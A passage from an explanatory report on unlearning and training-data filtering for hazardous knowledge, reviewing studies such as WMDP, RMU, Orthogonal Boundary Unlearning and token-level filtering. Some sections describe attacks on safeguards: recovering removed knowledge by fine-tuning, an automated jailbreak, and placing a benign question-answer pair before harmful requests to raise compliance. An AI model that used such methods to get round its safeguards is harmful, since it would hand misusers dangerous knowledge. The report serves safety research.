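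The 75.2 percent figure is better evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers wrote those questions without reference to the unlearned models' failures. It may still overstate the damage a careful developer would accept. For every method except RMU, the researchers continued unlearning until the model gave no harmful responses to the forget set, and more forgetting usually causes more damage.

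The definition also leaves out some real losses. If the forget set includes a basic description of COVID-19, a harmless question about the disease doesn't count as a hole, because Ko and colleagues treat the loss as intended, even though a patient who asks the question loses just as much. Their method can therefore detect damage that spreads from the forget set, but not a forget set that was too broad.

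The holes were hard to repair. The researchers tried retraining the model on the questions it had failed, or adding those questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning. In both cases, restoring good answers conflicted with removing the harmful content, and new holes appeared as the old ones closed. A developer's published list of repaired failures therefore does not show that the model is sound elsewhere.

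*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that the same problem occurs in models that process images as well as text, leaving holes in their written answers. It also suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons could make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, but does not test this.

### Tests that separate the two sets too neatly

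Even a test of nearby knowledge can be too easy if each question clearly concerns either what the model should forget or what it should keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that most unlearning benchmarks have this fault. For a model that must forget bioweapons, benchmarks typically use one set of questions about bioweapons and another about general knowledge, so the model could pass by reacting to a few conspicuous words. Real questions often involve both kinds of knowledge. One of the paper's examples is whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon, and no existing benchmark establishes whether the model should still be able to answer.

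The BLUR benchmark joins a question from the forget set to an unrelated question from the retain set and checks whether the model can still answer the harmless one. In one case, a version of Zephyr that had unlearned WMDP's topics received a question about cloning part of norovirus together with a request to state Euler's theorem in number theory. It gave none of the theorem, though it could give a garbled but recognisable account when asked about the theorem alone.

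Hu and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the original model's wording it reproduced in the same order. For Zephyr after gradient ascent, the average score on the harmless questions fell from 0.23 when they were asked alone to 0.06 when they were joined to a forget-set question. Some of this drop may not be due to unlearning, because any model has to divide its reply between two questions, and the researchers don't give the original model's score on the joined questions. A second measure suggests that unlearning was at least partly responsible. When the questions were joined, the perplexity of the replies, measured with the original model, rose from 1.4 to 2.1 for the original model but from 108 to 574 for the unlearned one.

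The other test puts words from the forget set into MMLU questions as wrong answers. In one algebra question, the researchers replaced a wrong number with "Mpro", a term from the hazardous biology texts. A student who knew the algebra would ignore it. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent on the changed questions, whereas gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB were barely affected and sometimes improved.

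Given this result, RMU's low virology scores may partly reflect a model that can't work normally when certain words are present. A model that fails at algebra because the word "Mpro" is on the page has not forgotten any algebra. Some of the virology that RMU seems to remove may likewise still be in the model, where students and researchers can't use it but an attacker could recover it by retraining the model.

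### Repairing the neighbours without restoring the target

If forgetting damages adjacent knowledge, a developer could try to repair that knowledge afterwards. Cheng and colleagues do this in two stages. They first raise the loss on the forget set while holding it steady on the remote part of the retain set, and accept damage to the adjacent part. They then retrain the model on the adjacent part, but remove from each update any component that would change the average loss on the forget set or on the remote part.

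They found that the obvious version of the second stage fails. The average loss on the forget set stayed the same, as intended, but the model started getting forgotten examples right again. An average can hide this kind of local recovery, just as it can hide a local loss of knowledge. Suppose the model has forgotten two examples and has a loss of 3 on each. If retraining on similar material lowers the first loss to 0.1 and raises the second to 5.9, the average is still 3, but the model has recovered the first example almost completely.

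To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues also penalise changes in the spread of the losses. They sort the losses before and after the repair from smallest to largest and compute

W₂ = √( (1/N) · Σ (loss after − loss before)² )

where N is the number of examples and the sum pairs the losses by rank. In the example, both losses have moved by 2.9, so W₂ is 2.9 and the penalty is large. The researchers report that their method retained more accuracy and forgot more thoroughly than earlier ones. Their main setting is the removal of one subclass from a larger class, such as one kind of object from a broader category of images. That is a much more clearly defined target than hazardous knowledge in a language model.

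### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

A more ambitious remedy is to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. Ronchetti's Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, a single-author preprint from October 2026, restricts every change to the model so that it can't affect the answers to chosen benign questions.

The method first runs benign questions through the model and records the activations that enter a given layer. These come from ConceptGuard, the collection of paired harmful and benign texts that Kale and Harris assembled. Each activation is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The arrows for benign questions don't point in every direction equally. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds a small number of directions that together account for a chosen share τ of the arrows' total squared length. If the columns of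 a matrix V are these directions, the projector

P = I − V · Vᵀ

deletes the part of any arrow that lies along them and leaves the rest. The method then replaces any proposed change ΔW to the layer's parameters with ΔW · P. When an activation h lies entirely along the protected directions, P · h is zero. The change therefore has no effect on it, and the layer's output is exactly what it was before.

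In a layer with only two inputs, where every benign activation points along (1, 0), P sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. If a hazardous request produces the activation (0.8, 0.6), the change can act only on (0, 0.6), which has 36 percent of the original squared length. If the hazardous activation is (0.99, 0.14), only about 2 percent remains. The more of the hazardous activation lies in the protected direction it shares with benign requests, the less of it the developer's change can act on.

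Ronchetti tested two versions of the method. One trains a small set of additional parameters by gradient ascent on hazardous text, with the projector applied to their inputs. The other, which requires no training, finds the main directions of the hazardous activations and subtracts them from the layer's parameters, again through the projector.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is exact only for activations that lie within the protected directions, and real benign activations usually lie partly outside them. With τ at 0.95, the part outside makes up at most 5 percent of the squared length, averaged over the questions used to find the directions. That does not limit the effect of the change, so a large change to the parameters could still do noticeable harm through the unprotected part. The guarantee also does not cover questions that differ from those in the sample, such as questions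 about diagnosing a firmware fault if none were included. Choosing the benign questions is therefore another decision about scope, much like choosing a retain set.

Ronchetti applied both versions to the last quarter of the layers in four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with τ at 0.95.

| Model | Version | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
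| Gemma-3-4B | Trained | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Untrained | 41.1 → 39.1 | 57.1 → 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Trained | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Untrained | 49.3 → 48.2 | 73.9 → 73.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Trained | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Untrained | 42.7 → 41.6 | 58.0 → 57.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | Trained | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | Untrained | 38.4 → 31.5 | 52.4 → 41.1 |

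On three of the models, the method removed almost none of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures. Of the three, Gemma's WMDP score fell the most, from 41.1 to 39.1 percent, but its MMLU score fell by slightly more. Granite lost much of its hazardous knowledge, but its MMLU score collapsed. Changing the amount of protection didn't solve the problem. With τ at 0.90, the untrained version lowered Gemma's WMDP score to 35.0 percent, but also lowered its MMLU score to 49.6 percent. With τ at 0.99, its MMLU score rose back to 56.5 percent, but its WMDP score also rose, to 40.1 percent.

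The preprint's more impressive results concern refusals. The trained version of the method reduced Qwen's compliance with harmful ConceptGuard requests from 22.5 percent to 3.9 percent, and Qwen still responded to every benign request. But the benign score counts any response, whether or not it is correct. The unmodified Qwen also scored 100 percent, as did a version Ronchetti trained without any protection. The score therefore provides no evidence that the projector preserved useful knowledge.

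Refusals also rose only in models that already refused a fair number of harmful requests. SmolLM3 almost never refused before or after the change. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly pushes models towards refusal and doesn't erase the underlying facts. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, this is suppression rather than removal.

The preprint also claims that the forgetting lasts. The protected version of Qwen did not regain its lost WMDP accuracy during 100 steps of further training on hazardous text, while the unprotected version regained half of its loss within 30 steps. But the protected versions had lost only about one percentage point, or roughly 20 of the 1,987 questions, so they had little to regain.

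### Whether enough remains to remove

Ronchetti found that protecting benign knowledge left free most of the directions in which a developer could change the model, which eases the worry that methods of this kind might use them all up. In the layers that the method edits, protecting 95 percent of the benign activations' squared length took up 8.0 percent of the dimensions on average.

That measurement used only 100 benign questions. In a separate measurement at other points in the same models, the protected share rose from 4.0 percent of the dimensions with 10 questions to 16.0 percent with 100 and 26.6 percent with 500. With 500 questions and τ at 0.99, it reached 59 percent. The available room shrinks as the developer protects more kinds of benign knowledge or protects them more strictly. But the protected share grows more slowly than the number of questions, since 50 times as many questions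 took up less than seven times as many dimensions.

Free dimensions are also useful only if the hazardous knowledge depends on them. In the two-input example, half of the dimensions are free in both cases, but the change can reach 36 percent of one hazardous activation and only 2 percent of the other, so the number of free dimensions doesn't distinguish the two cases. The small drops in WMDP scores suggest that much of the hazardous knowledge lies along protected directions, although it could also be in layers the method never edited. Editing earlier layers and measuring how much of the hazardous activations the projector deletes would help decide between these explanations.

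A further test shows that protected knowledge can help an attacker. When Ronchetti placed one benign question and its answer before each harmful request, the unmodified Qwen's rate of compliance rose from 17.9 to 37.4 percent. With the trained version of the method, the rate rose from 1.5 to 15.8 percent, but with the version trained without protection, it fell from 4.2 percent to zero. Ronchetti's explanation is that unprotected training had damaged the model's ability to process the benign example, so the example could no longer lead it towards a harmful answer. If that is right, the method preserved an ability that makes a model useful to a defender but also easier to misuse.

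These results come from small models and mostly from cybersecurity, and Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU or NPO. Cybersecurity may be an especially hard case. Li and colleagues argue that most knowledge in the field serves both attack and defence. Biology, they argue, includes some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, that a model could lose with little harm to medicine. Nobody has yet tested Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning on such a narrow target.

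## Whether a model must know about harm to avoid it

Removing too much knowledge makes a model less useful. Some critics of selective forgetting claim that removing too much can also make a model less safe, because a model that has no knowledge of a danger can't recognise it, refuse to help with it, warn a user about it or help someone defend against it.

These four abilities need different knowledge. The table uses the example of botulinum toxin, which can form in badly preserved food.

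| Ability | Example | What the model has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Tell a question about purifying the toxin from one about making cheese | That the toxin is a poison |
| Refuse | Decline to explain how to purify it | The same, plus when to decline |
| Warn | Tell someone bottling beans at home that boiling the jars isn't enough | Which everyday conditions let the toxin form |
| Help a defender | Help a hospital laboratory identify the toxin in a sample | How the toxin behaves and how tests detect it |

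None of these requires knowing how to produce the toxin in quantity. But warning and defending come closer, because the conditions a home cook should avoid are the ones a poisoner would want to create.

Refusal also matters less when a model lacks the harmful knowledge, since it has none to reveal. Refusal is still useful because the model might make up an answer, or the user might paste in the missing information, as in the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, and ask the model to summarise or translate it.

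### Evidence from toxic text

Most of the evidence for the critics' claim comes from experiments on toxic language, such as insults, threats and slurs. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an automatic rating tool, and removed those above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic language and tested it on new examples.

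The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. Models trained with the inverse filter identified it best on every dataset. The strictest filter, which left 61 percent of the data, also lowered average performance on question answering unrelated to toxicity by 2.7 percent. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller quantity of data may explain this. But the inverse filter removed 8 percent of the data and raised performance by 1.7 percent, while a toxicity filter that removed only 5 percent lowered it by 0.7 percent, so quantity is probably not the whole explanation.

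Leaving a toxic source out of pretraining can reduce a model's ability to recognise toxicity only slightly. When Longpre and colleagues left out books, one of the most toxic sources in their second collection, the model's score on the hardest toxicity identification test fell from 84.1 to 82.6. Fine-tuning on labelled examples may have taught the model some of what it missed in pretraining.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to control afterwards. Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts have to share directions in its activations. They define the entanglement of concept i as

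E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares its direction completely with another concept. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept dropped sharply as the researchers added more examples of it. If the same is true of toxicity, a model that has seen little toxic text can't suppress it without also disturbing unrelated concepts.

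To test this on language models, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity: prompting the model to be respectful, steering its activations away from the toxic direction while it generated text, and fine-tuning it on pairs of better and worse answers with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

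The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on text the models write in response to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about demographic groups. Loss is measured on ordinary text, so a higher value means more damage to the model's general ability.

| Method | Clean: toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
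|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model at first but less toxic after every intervention. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data and rose beyond that. Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability, so comparing settings with similar losses is fairer. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but more toxic on a second set of prompts, scoring 14.28 against 13.33. Its advantage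 is therefore clearest for mild interventions.

Only one of their tests involved harmful requests. With strong steering, an automated jailbreak succeeded on 46 percent of 200 requests with the clean model and 38.5 percent with the 4chan model. Some of that 15-request difference could be chance.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied refusal more directly, in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models on different mixtures. They then gave each model ordinary chat training, which included examples of refusals, and fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens refusals. Finally, they measured how many harmful requests each model complied with.

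| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6 |
| With refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1 |
| With moral education | 20.0 |

The last three rows are cumulative. Training only on the safest text made the model comply more often, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its never having seen unsafe patterns. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the safest subset covers fewer facts and less varied language, which could have weakened the model in other ways. The test also measures whether refusals persist after later training, not whether the model could learn to refuse.

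The rewritten text supports the critics' claim less than the second row does. In one example, a web page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why they were wrong. Models trained with such text did better than the model trained on the raw web. A model may therefore need an account of the harm more than the harmful material. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports no obvious loss of capability from starting such interventions sooner.

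### Refusing medical questions without medical knowledge

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that one kind of filtering made refusal easier to teach. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 1.8 billion parameters in four ways. They trained the baseline model on all the data. For the second, they removed whole medical documents. For the third, called loss masking, they left medical words in the training text but did not train the model to predict them. For the fourth, called token removal, they replaced the medical words with a placeholder.

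Once each model had been through ordinary chat training, the researchers fine-tuned it to give a one-sentence refusal to questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of commonly searched medical questions, and to answer questions from Alpaca, a general set with the medical questions removed. They repeated this with three random seeds, tested the models on held-out questions from both sets, and used another language model to identify the refusals.

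| Training data | Medical questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refused about twice as often as the baseline | No notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | Refused slightly less often than the baseline | No notable increase in refusals |
| Document filtering | Poor separation from general questions | Refused almost as often as medical questions |

In a second version of the test, the models produced a special refusal marker instead of a sentence. The results were broadly similar, though document filtering did somewhat better.

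A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford suggest that it learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to separate medical from non-medical words. The classifiers did only marginally worse on the filtered models than on the baseline, and the gap closed as the models grew. Much smaller models, with 61 million parameters, could still identify medical text, but token filtering made it substantially harder to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

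The refusal test was also fairly easy. The models were supposed to refuse every medical question, so they never had to tell a dangerous question from a harmless one. HealthSearchQA includes questions that a real assistant should answer, such as whether lung cancer can be cured. If the models were reacting to unfamiliar words, they might also refuse harmless questions about any other subject missing from their training. To check this, researchers could also filter a harmless subject, such as cricket, out of the training data and see whether a model that has learned to refuse medical questions refuses questions about cricket too.

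### Toxicity and medicine

The results conflict less than they appear to. The toxicity studies filtered whole documents, which also did badly in the medical test. Only token removal clearly beat the baseline there, and none of the toxicity studies tried it.

Whether a model must know about harm to avoid it probably also depends on the subject. Toxicity is largely a manner of speaking. A threat can consist entirely of words that also appear in recipes and news reports, so clean training text includes the words but not their use in threats. Medicine is a body of knowledge with its own vocabulary, and a question about an arterial thrombus is unfamiliar to a model whose training text never included the term. Rathi and Radford give much the same explanation, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models may need to understand harm to avoid tendencies such as toxicity, but not to avoid using precise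 knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that filtering training data seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones, but it still leaves a role for filtering technical topics. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues from small models in an artificial setting that unsafe behaviour can emerge even when the training data is safe. If so, developers can't rely on filtering to produce good behaviour, even if it limits what a model knows.

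On this account, a model may need to know only that a kind of harm exists, not how to cause it. Most people know that nerve agents are deadly without knowing how to make one, and that is enough to recognise a request for a recipe and refuse it. The experiments support this account for recognition and refusal, but two ordinary cases show why such general knowledge may not be enough for the other abilities.

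### The nurse and the programmer

Suppose a nurse asks what to do for a patient who swallowed 12 grams of paracetamol four hours ago and feels well. A model with almost no medical knowledge could tell from the wording that the question concerns an overdose and refuse to answer, but refusing would be wrong. A good answer would warn that this dose can destroy the liver, that patients often feel well for the first day, and that the antidote works best within about eight hours of the overdose.

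A model that knows only that overdoses are dangerous can still give some warnings, such as telling a worried parent to call a poison centre. A nurse needs more detail, including the dose at which the drug becomes toxic, which a poisoner would also want to know. If a developer removes that fact to stop the poisoner, the model can no longer warn the nurse that a dose is toxic.

If the model has lost the contents and hasn't learned to refuse, the nurse may get a false answer. When asked how adults usually get botulism, Rathi and Radford's baseline model correctly described contaminated food, while the loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. That mistake is easy to notice, but a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph would be much harder to spot. Teaching the model to refuse would at least prevent such answers, so filtering works better with refusal training than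 alone.

Suppose a programmer asks whether the code for an online shop is exploitable. A model could recognize the subject from the word "exploitable" and refuse, but the shop would be as vulnerable as before. If the programmer asked only for the code to run faster, the model would have to notice without prompting that the code inserts a customer's text directly into a database command, which allows SQL injection, before it could warn them.

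Vulnerable code is more like toxic text than like medicine in this respect. It consists of the same commands as safe code in a different arrangement, so a model trained without any security material probably wouldn't detect anything unusual in it and might even write the same flaw into new code. The model needs to know that this arrangement is dangerous and that the fix is to pass the customer's text separately from the command.

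In both cases, a developer who wants to keep warnings should put the names, effects, early signs and remedies of hazards in the retain set, and confine the forget set to production and attack methods where these can be separated from the warnings. Rathi and Radford's filter covered symptoms, diagnoses and treatments along with the rest of clinical medicine, so their results don't show how well a model would warn people if it had lost only the dangerous part of a subject.

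### The abilities still to test

These experiments tested recognition and refusal, but not warning or helping a defender. A test of warning would give filtered and unfiltered models ordinary requests that contain an unstated danger and count how often each model points it out. For example, a user who has bleach and ammonia might ask for a stronger cleaning mixture. Mixing the two releases toxic gas, and a model that doesn't know this might write the instructions without a warning.

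For defenders, the closest evidence is the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, but that test is much easier than diagnosing a poisoning or repairing a program. A better test would give defenders a realistic task and compare how well they do with a filtered model, a filtered model plus reference material, and an unfiltered model. Refusal rates can't replace either test, because a model that refused every question about cleaning products would get a perfect score without warning users about the toxic gas that some of those products produce when mixed.

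## Setting the line with definitions, classifiers and thresholds

Suppose a developer has decided that a model should keep warnings about a hazard and lose the methods for causing it. To filter the training data, someone has to define harmful text, collect examples that do and don't fit the definition, train a classifier on them and choose a threshold. Each step can move the line between kept and deleted text, even if nobody intends it.

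### How experts wrote WMDP

Experiments on filtering dangerous biology have mostly taken their target from WMDP, which is a set of test questions rather than a definition of harm. Li and colleagues wanted any researcher to be able to measure hazardous knowledge, but a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. They therefore divided knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general biology, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The middle level is expert knowledge, such as methods for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The highest is instructions for making a weapon. WMDP's questions cover the middle level, in the hope that a model without that knowledge couldn't produce the instructions.

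Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take. In biology, the steps run from having the idea, through designing, building and testing an agent, to releasing it. The writers then looked for knowledge that relates to the hazardous knowledge in one of three ways. The table gives an example of each, with a possible legitimate use of the same knowledge.

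| Relation to the hazard | Example | A legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Research on making known pathogens more transmissible, which comes before developing new ones | Spotting a dangerous natural strain early |
| Neighbour | Questions about chemical synthesis that come close to sensitive material | Making industrial chemicals |
| Component | Parts of a cyberweapon, such as its payload or trigger | Testing a company's defences |

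At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more experts judged whether each biology or chemistry question revealed anything sensitive. Outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls.

### When a proxy becomes the target

These choices make sense for a measuring tool. Someone who can answer questions about topics closely related to a hazardous one probably knows something about the hazardous topic itself, so the score is informative even if every question is harmless. But a developer who deletes the related knowledge from a model loses all its legitimate uses, and the model becomes safer only if the hazardous knowledge is removed too.

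Li and colleagues tested whether WMDP scores also reflect dangerous knowledge that the benchmark leaves out. While writing WMDP, they had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the scores do reflect such knowledge. But both sets of questions came from the same writing process, and with only 122 questions, chance alone can shift a score by about eight points in either direction. A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a high score doesn't show that a model can combine that knowledge into a working plan.

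Part of the WMDP score measures skill at guessing from the answer options rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would get 46 percent of the public biology questions right. Three language models that were given the four answers but not the question scored between 50 and 55 percent. A filter could therefore lower the score partly by making a model worse at guessing. To reduce this effect, the researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also used a version of the test that never shows the four options together and records which answer the model gives the highest probability.

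Their experiment is also somewhat circular, because they built their filter from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set, which include the papers Li and colleagues used to write the test questions. A good result shows that the filter removes what WMDP tests, but not that the benchmark's topics were well chosen. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would need precise boundaries but leave that problem aside, which is reasonable in a study of whether filtering works. A company that copied the filter, however, would also adopt judgements that Li and colleagues made for a test, such as their view that the public gains little from wide access to information about viral vectors.

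### Six classifiers for weapons text

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started from a "constitution", a written set of rules describing which CBRN content counts as harmful. They compared six ways of finding such content.

| Method | How it judges a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless texts |
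| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the rules and flags violations |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | A model further trained on harmful texts predicts the document much better than the original model does |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, but with the harmful texts in the model's prompt |
| FastText | A very cheap classifier learns from single words and pairs of adjacent words |
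| Named entities | A program measures how densely terms from a list of dangerous names occur |

To compare the methods, the researchers needed documents they already knew to be harmful or harmless, and they had none, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model trained only to be helpful, without the usual safety training, wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

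They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, R, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The prompted classifier came first with 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came second with 0.94.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so Chen and colleagues scanned everything with the small fine-tuned classifier. They tested two additions to it, the list of dangerous names alongside it and the prompted classifier as a second step. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on the same amount of unfiltered data.

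The list of names did not consistently improve results. Adding the prompted classifier, which had scored best on the synthetic texts, made the filter useless, as models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. Every synthetic text was an answer to an exam question, whereas harmful knowledge on the web may be one paragraph in a long review article or a few replies in a forum. A classifier that is excellent at distinguishing answers to two exams can still miss such passages. The second is that a prompt may convey a subtle definition of harm less well than labelled examples do.

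It's also possible that the prompted classifier applied the rules correctly. WMDP's questions cover middle-level knowledge that their writers considered safe to publish, so a document could teach a model the answers without breaking a rule about weapons. A classifier that didn't flag such documents would follow the definition but appear to fail on the test. The published results don't show which explanation is right. Experts could find out by reading a sample of the real documents on which the two classifiers disagreed.

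The researchers read some of the documents that their filter flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. Such a check can reveal harmless documents that a filter would delete, but not harmful ones that it missed.

### From 33.7 to 30.8 percent

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier on its own, with a threshold of 0.939. At that setting, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this fall of 2.9 points a 33 percent reduction, because a model that knew nothing would still get 25 percent by guessing:

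(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Expressing the result this way is fair, since guessing alone would score about 25 points. But the advantage was only 8.7 points to begin with, so small errors in the scores have a larger effect on the percentage. Each of the two scores has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the 33 percent figure has a standard error of between five and six percentage points.

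The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the material. It scored well below the 46 percent that anyone could get on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. The experiment therefore can't show how much the same filter would remove from a model with good knowledge of the subject.

To check whether filtering removed too much, the researchers measured performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately. Performance did not fall significantly on any of these at the chosen threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy. Filtering too aggressively hurt chemistry and biology most, as expected, because they are the subjects closest to the target.

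### A blocklist and a second stage

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives much more detail about what its filters deleted. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. A language model read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in general text. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A random sample of the list includes "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics".

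On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were on target. In the second stage, a classifier scores each piece of a flagged document and deletes the whole document if any score is above the threshold. Nearly all the labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 real web pages that another model had labelled. Both additions should help the classifier handle the variety of real documents, which Chen and colleagues suspected was a problem for their own filter.

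The choice of stages and threshold greatly affected how much text was lost. The blocklist alone removed 8.42 percent of the 410 million documents in the main part of pretraining, or about 34.5 million. With the classifier added at a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 0.94 percent, or about 3.9 million. Adding the classifier kept roughly eight of every nine documents that the blocklist alone would have removed.

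For most of their two-stage filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used a much lower threshold, 0.0105. They chose it because it removed about 5 percent of the documents in the final part of pretraining, which contains more science. They say they preferred to delete too much rather than too little.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each combination of filters. "Both" means the blocklist followed by the classifier. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

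| Main part | Final part | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Both | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both | Both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

All the filtered models scored close to chance with the options hidden but 34 to 37 percent with the options shown, so they either kept some of the knowledge or could guess better than chance without it. Deleting more documents didn't clearly help. In the final part of pretraining, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 percent of documents, while both stages together removed 4.96 percent. Two models used only the blocklist in the main part of pretraining. Of these, the one that also used it alone in the final part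 did better on one version of WMDP and worse on the other. Differences of a point or two may be chance, but the table gives a developer little reason to delete nearly twice as many documents.

General abilities hardly changed, but the effect on related knowledge is less clear. The researchers tested harmless biology separately, using MMLU's school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics, where a loss is most likely, because these subjects overlapped too much with WMDP.

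The main advantage of filtering over unlearning was that its effects lasted longer. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers from the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining.

Besides filtering the training data, they also tried adding false information about the target topics to it. This didn't work better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The models may have learned enough about biology, even from false texts, to guess better.

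If filtering has lasting effects, its mistakes will persist as well. But developers still have the removed text, and Rathi and Radford expect that they could use it to train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently. This would give vetted users a more complete version of the model without a second pretraining run.

### Cutting tokens instead of documents

Both of these filters either keep or delete a whole document. One of the texts that Rathi and Radford labelled for their own filter is about growing vegetables in water, and it mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. If such an article had 1,000 tokens, 40 of them medical, deleting it would lose 24 harmless tokens for every medical one. A perfect token filter would remove only the 40 medical tokens.

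Keeping the whole article is also a problem, because models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. A document filter that aims to catch every fragment has to delete a lot of harmless text around them.

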